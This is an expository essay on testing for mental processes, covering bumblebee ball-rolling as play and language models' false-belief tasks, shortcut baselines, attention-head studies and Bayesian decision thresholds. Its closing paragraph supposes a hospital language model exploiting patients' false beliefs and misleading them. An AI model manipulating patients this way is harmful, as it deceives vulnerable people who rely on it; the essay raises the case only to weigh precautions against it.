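During an earlier study in which bumblebees learned to roll balls for food, researchers noticed that the bees also rolled balls for no apparent benefit. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments to find out whether this was play. They used the biologist Gordon Burghardt's five criteria, which say that play has no immediate use, is voluntary or rewarding in itself, differs in form from useful behaviour, recurs without being rigidly repetitive, and begins when the animal is not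 under stress.

An office worker who bounces a tennis ball off a wall meets all five criteria. Macaques that handle stones and otters that juggle them apparently do too. In bees, the process to test for is finding the rolling itself rewarding, meaning that rolling a ball makes a bee more likely to come back and roll another, whether or not the bee enjoys it.

In the first experiment, 45 bees from one colony had access to an arena for three hours a day over 18 days. A clear path led from the nest to unlimited sugar water and pollen. Nine loose wooden balls lay to the right of the path, and nine balls were fixed to the floor on the left. The bees could reach the food without touching any of them.

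The researchers counted 910 rolls, with individual bees making between 1 and 117. They counted a roll only if the bee had approached the ball head-on and kept rolling for at least 0.4 seconds, to exclude accidental bumps. Before their first roll, the bees entered the two areas about equally often, 118 times for the area with loose balls and 99 for the area with fixed balls. Afterwards they entered the loose-ball area 1,467 times and the fixed-ball area 952 times.

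Bees rolled most when they were about three to seven days old, but in this experiment the young bees were also new to the balls. The second experiment separated age from novelty by introducing balls to 13 bees no more than three days old and 33 bees more than ten days old. The young bees averaged 11 rolls each and the older ones 4. Many young mammals also play more at first and then less as they grow up.

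For the third experiment, the researchers borrowed a method others had used to show that rats find social play rewarding. They gave 42 bees alternating access to a yellow chamber and a blue one, only one of which contained loose balls. Each bee then chose between the two chambers, both now empty, with baffles that kept it from seeing inside. The odds of choosing yellow were about 5.5 times as high for bees that had found balls in the yellow chamber as for those that had found them in the blue. With so few bees, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 24.

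### Which explanations the bee experiments exclude

The paper considers several explanations besides play.

| Explanation | What the bees did | Excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental bumping | Left a clear path to reach the balls and favoured the loose ones | Largely |
| Looking for food | Never probed or bit the balls, and most kept rolling on later days after they had found food | Largely |
| Clearing clutter | Rolled balls in all directions, including towards the path | Largely |
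| Mating | Males rolled balls 330 times without showing mating behaviour | Yes |
| Rigid habit, like a caged bear's pacing | Varied the length and distance of their rolls | Largely |
| Stress | Had plenty of food, and gave no defensive buzz | Probably |
| Lack of anything else to do | Lived in a laboratory with little stimulation | No |

Bees that roll balls for lack of stimulation could still be playing, since bored people play too. A more serious problem is that the comparison chamber in the third experiment was empty. Bees might prefer a colour they associate with objects of any kind, whether or not the objects roll. Fixed balls in the other chamber would have been a better control. In the first experiment, the researchers cleaned the loose balls only before each day's session, so the balls might have gathered more scent from other bees as the session went on.

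Pattison's *Fly ball!* reports a 2025 Harvard study in which researchers used rotating stripes to steer fruit flies towards small balls. The flies showed little interest at first, but later grabbed, threw and walked on the balls. The study recorded nearly 30,000 interactions by 48 flies. The flies came to prefer balls that did not move, apparently because they valued stability. So acrobatic handling of a ball can be part of learning which objects are stable. Bees looking for stability should have chosen the fixed balls, so their preference for the loose ones is better evidence of play than the fact that they rolled them.

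Flies may meet the play criteria in other circumstances. Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth use much the same five criteria in *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, and Leipzig University (2025) reports that their flies voluntarily and repeatedly visited a small carousel. Either flies play too, or behavior simpler than play can meet the criteria. A mindless robot that met all five would make the second possibility more likely.

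For the four-outcome table, a suitable mindless reference case is an imaginary clockwork bee that wanders about and climbs over whatever it meets.

| | Unlike the clockwork bee | Like the clockwork bee |
|---|---|---|
| **Like a person at play** | Bees return to loose balls more than to fixed ones, though neither gives food. | A bee that climbs onto a loose ball makes it roll. |
| **Unlike a person at play** | A bee grips the ball with all its legs and rides it. | Bees roll balls no faster with practice, whereas people usually get better at their games. |

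Galpayage Dona and colleagues argue that the bees' lack of improvement at rolling balls suggests play, because bees do get faster at useful tasks such as handling flowers. This is weak evidence either way, since nobody has shown that bees would find faster rolling more rewarding.

### How likely is it that the bees were playing?

The bees returned more often to the loose balls and preferred the colour where they had found balls. Suppose bees that find rolling rewarding would produce this result 60% of the time. The two sets of assumptions below differ only in the rival explanations they include.

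- **Tested rivals only.** If rolling is not rewarding, the explanation is one of those the researchers checked, such as accident or a search for food. These would produce the result 2% of the time. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.02, or 30.
- **One rival missed.** If rolling is not rewarding, there is a 30% chance that scent on the balls and a dislike of empty chambers explain the result. This rival would produce it 50% of the time. The remaining 70% goes to the tested rivals. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02), or about 3.7.

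All these figures are invented. An investigator who starts 20% confident that bees play should end 88% confident under the first set of assumptions and 48% under the second. The next table starts from the tested rivals and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Likelihood ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 88% |
| Bees that play produce the result 30% of the time, not 60% | 15 | 79% |
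| Tested rivals produce it 4% of the time, not 2% | 15 | 79% |
| Starting probability is 10%, not 20% | 30 | 77% |
| The missed rival has a 30% share | 3.7 | 48% |

The missed rival affects the ratio most. Even a 5% share would lower it to about 14. Changing the controls would therefore help more than repeating the same experiments with more bees. Experimenters could put fixed balls in the second chamber and replace the balls with clean ones during each session.

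Galpayage Dona told National Geographic that bees "are not little robots that just respond to stimuli" and that some of their activities might be pleasurable. The evidence for pleasure is weaker, because rewards might change a bee's behaviour without the bee feeling anything. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, count play among several signs that together make insect experience more probable. They also describe a negative control for a different emotion, hopelessness. After repeated shocks that they cannot escape, many animals, and even decapitated cockroaches, stop trying to escape when they could, which looks like hopelessness.

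Antidepressants relieve this state in some intact insects, but Chittka and colleagues expect that they would not do so in an animal without a working connection to its brain. If so, the drug's effect would be better evidence of feeling than the passivity is. A similar experiment could test whether drugs that alter reward in the bee's brain change its rolling, but the result would not convince someone who thinks reward needs no feeling.

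### Do language models attribute false beliefs?

In the best-known test of whether children understand other people's beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "the basket" seems to understand that Sally believes something false.

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave stories of this kind to people and to three language models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B. They tested each model in 15 separate chats. They used new stories as well as published ones so that a model could not succeed just by recalling the text. Both the people and the models got almost everything right.

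In the control stories, somebody moved a different object while the character was away. A program that always named the last place mentioned would therefore fail, but one that always named the object's original place would pass both kinds of story. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes 40 new tasks that the psychologist Michal Kosinski used to address this problem. Each task also included stories in which the character knew the truth, and versions with the answers reversed. A model had to get all eight stories right to solve a task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

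Strachan and colleagues also tested the models on *faux pas*, remarks that offend because the speaker does not know something. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible just after Jill has bought them, and the question is whether Lisa knew they were new. LLaMA2 outscored people on this test, with a perfect score in all but one run, while GPT-4 usually answered that there was not enough information to tell.

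The correct answer was always that the speaker did not know, so a program that gave that answer every time would also score 100%. The researchers therefore wrote new stories, each in three versions. One suggested that the speaker did not know, one suggested that the speaker did, and one gave no clue. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2 answered much the same when the speaker seemed to know as when there was no clue. GPT-4 apparently had trouble with the original question because it was cautious. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it always answered that the speaker did not know.

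### Shortcuts and simple baselines

Even a model that passes tests with new stories might rely on a familiar script. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman slightly changed standard stories so that the character would no longer hold a false belief. In one standard story, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if the bag were opaque.

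*Understanding Large Language Models* suggests that models trained only on text might be excused for these failures because they have never seen a transparent bag. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether such failures concerned beliefs or the physics of containers. They also gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. An investigator who assumed that people would pass every one would have judged the models too harshly for failing.

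The order in which a passage mentions the places is another possible shortcut. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models whose internal settings are public. Their 192 passages varied whether the character saw the object move and which place was mentioned first and last, so a program that always chose the first or last place would score 50%.

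The models scored 56.4% on average. The best scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Of the 41 models, 14 responded reliably to what the character knew. Larger models generally did better, but all 41 were small by 2026 standards.

Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models are more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". This bias was no larger in people than in many of the models, so patterns in language could explain it in both. Those patterns could not explain how strongly people responded to what John had seen.

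The table summarises how the models compare with some simple baselines.

| Simple baseline | Do the models beat it? |
|---|---|
| Recalling a published story | Yes, on newly written stories |
| Always naming the original place | GPT-4 does on most of Kosinski's tasks |
| Always naming the first or last place mentioned | 14 of Trott and colleagues' 41 models do so reliably |
| Always answering that the speaker did not know | GPT-4 does, but LLaMA2 does so only in part |
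| Following the usual script when the story has changed | GPT-3.5 often does not, and newer reasoning models do better |
| Choosing words by similarity in a game of secret clues | The models tested did worse than this baseline |

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested newer models in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's kinds of change and gave them to models that work through a problem before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude. These models were consistently harder to mislead. De Haan and colleagues think this is because the models are better at finding the right solution, not because they have acquired a new way of thinking about minds.

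The last row of the table comes from *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), which cites an experiment with Decrypto, a game in which players must consider what teammates and opponents know. The paper also cites a study in which a program searched for stories that models would find difficult. GPT-4o was right only 9% of the time on those stories, and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. Because the program chose the stories to be difficult, these scores do not show how often the models fail on ordinary ones.

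Acting on a belief seems harder than answering a question about it. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes tasks in which a model must plan and act so that someone ends up with a particular belief. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high when the belief was false as when it was true. A model that succeeded with 90% of true beliefs would therefore succeed with about 59% of false ones. People also found false beliefs harder, so the difficulty alone is not evidence that the model works differently from a human.

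### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Researchers have also looked for signs of the process inside the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues could determine from two small models' internal activity both what a character believed and what was actually true. The models evidently represented the two separately, though this does not show that they used the information to answer.

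Sahin and colleagues tested that by intervening on attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They ran the model on two versions of a story, copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. Some heads in the middle layers tracked whether a belief was out of date, and heads in later layers then retrieved the right place.

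The mindless control was a photograph. In one story, a food truck moves after somebody photographs it, and the model has to say where the photograph shows the truck. A photograph can be out of date, as a belief can, but it has no mind. Other controls were short computer programs in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes.

Largely the same middle-layer heads handled beliefs, photographs and code. Sahin and colleagues then calculated how these heads' activity differed between outdated and up-to-date cases, and added that difference while the model answered a question about a belief. A difference taken from photographs shifted the answer slightly more than one taken from beliefs. One taken from code had about three-quarters of the effect.

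On the standard interpretation, by contrast, part of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no mechanism in the model used only for beliefs, though they do not rule one out. They tested simple stories on two fairly small models, so larger models may differ.

The four-outcome table for the language models combines several of these results.

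| | Unlike the simple baselines | Like a simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **Like people** | GPT-4 usually names the right place in new stories, whether or not the character knows the truth. | LLaMA2 says that the speaker in a faux pas story did not know, as a program with one fixed answer would. |
| **Unlike people** | GPT-4 says that it is unclear whether the speaker knew, though it rates ignorance as more likely. | LLaMA2 gives much the same answer when a story implies that the speaker knew as when it gives no clue. |

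### How likely is it that a model attributes beliefs?

Suppose a recent model passes both a new standard story and a new story with a transparent bag. The process under test is tracking what the character believes and using that to answer. The figures for both stories are invented. A model with the process would pass the standard story 95% of the time and the altered one 90% of the time. A model that relies on shortcuts would pass the standard story 90% of the time, so the ratio for that story is only about 1.06.

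- **Shortcuts rarely survive the change.** A model that relies on them passes the altered story 10% of the time. The ratio for both stories is (0.95 ÷ 0.9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 9.5.
- **Shortcuts often survive the change.** Ullman's examples have been public since 2023, and a model trained on them may have learned to look out for transparent bags. It passes the altered story 70% of the time. The ratio is (0.95 ÷ 0.9) × (0.9 ÷ 0.7), or about 1.4.

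Starting from 50%, the probability rises to 90% in the first case and 58% in the second. Lowering the figure for a model with the process from 90% to 80% would hardly matter, since the ratio in the first case would still be above 8. The assumption about shortcuts matters far more, for much the same reason that human signs are weaker evidence when they are copied. Writing new stories does not settle whether that assumption holds if the stories repeat a known kind of change.

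The definition of the process can matter even more. Suppose that attributing a belief requires treating it differently from an outdated photograph. A rival explanation is then that the model merely checks any record against the facts. Such a model might pass the standard story 95% of the time and the altered one 85% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 1.06 and leaves the probability at 51%. The same answers are now almost no evidence of the process.

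A better test for the narrower process would use something that changes beliefs but not photographs. Telling Sally that the marble is in the box changes her belief, but it doesn't change a photograph of the marble in the basket. Sahin and colleagues have not yet tested stories in which a character receives several messages, some of them false. If a model tracked these changes correctly, its success would be harder to explain as merely checking old records, although it could still succeed without any experience of its own.

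### When one kind of error costs more

An investigator may have to act before anyone settles these questions. It is then reasonable to treat the process as present if its probability is above a threshold that depends on the cost of each error:

threshold = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%. Bayne and colleagues note that some people, citing the precautionary principle, prefer a test that misses few conscious beings even if it wrongly includes others. This is a reason to lower the threshold but not to report a higher probability, because the harm of ignoring a bee's enjoyment doesn't make the bee more likely to enjoy rolling balls.

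Someone who keeps bumblebees in a laboratory could give them a few wooden balls. If bees that play have a 20% chance of enjoying it, and other bees get nothing from the balls, the earlier probabilities of 88% and 48% for play give a probability of enjoyment of about 18% or 10%. The balls are cheap, so wrongly withholding them might be 19 times as bad as wrongly providing them. The keeper should then provide them if the probability of enjoyment is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, which it is in both cases. Wrongly banning the keeping of bees for research would be a much greater loss, so a ban would need a higher probability.

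Different uses of a language model can call for opposite precautions. Suppose a hospital wants a model to pass information between staff who know different things about a patient. If wrongly trusting the model to keep track of who knows what would be four times as bad as wrongly doing without it, the threshold for relying on it is an 80% probability that it can keep track. The hospital could rely on the model at 90% but not at 58%, so better tests for shortcuts would be worthwhile first.

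Now suppose the hospital worries that the model could exploit patients' false beliefs. Failing to guard against this might be nine times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions, which gives a threshold of 10%. The hospital should take precautions under either assumption about shortcuts. It also doesn't need to settle whether the model treats beliefs differently from photographs, because a model that only tracks outdated information could still mislead a patient.
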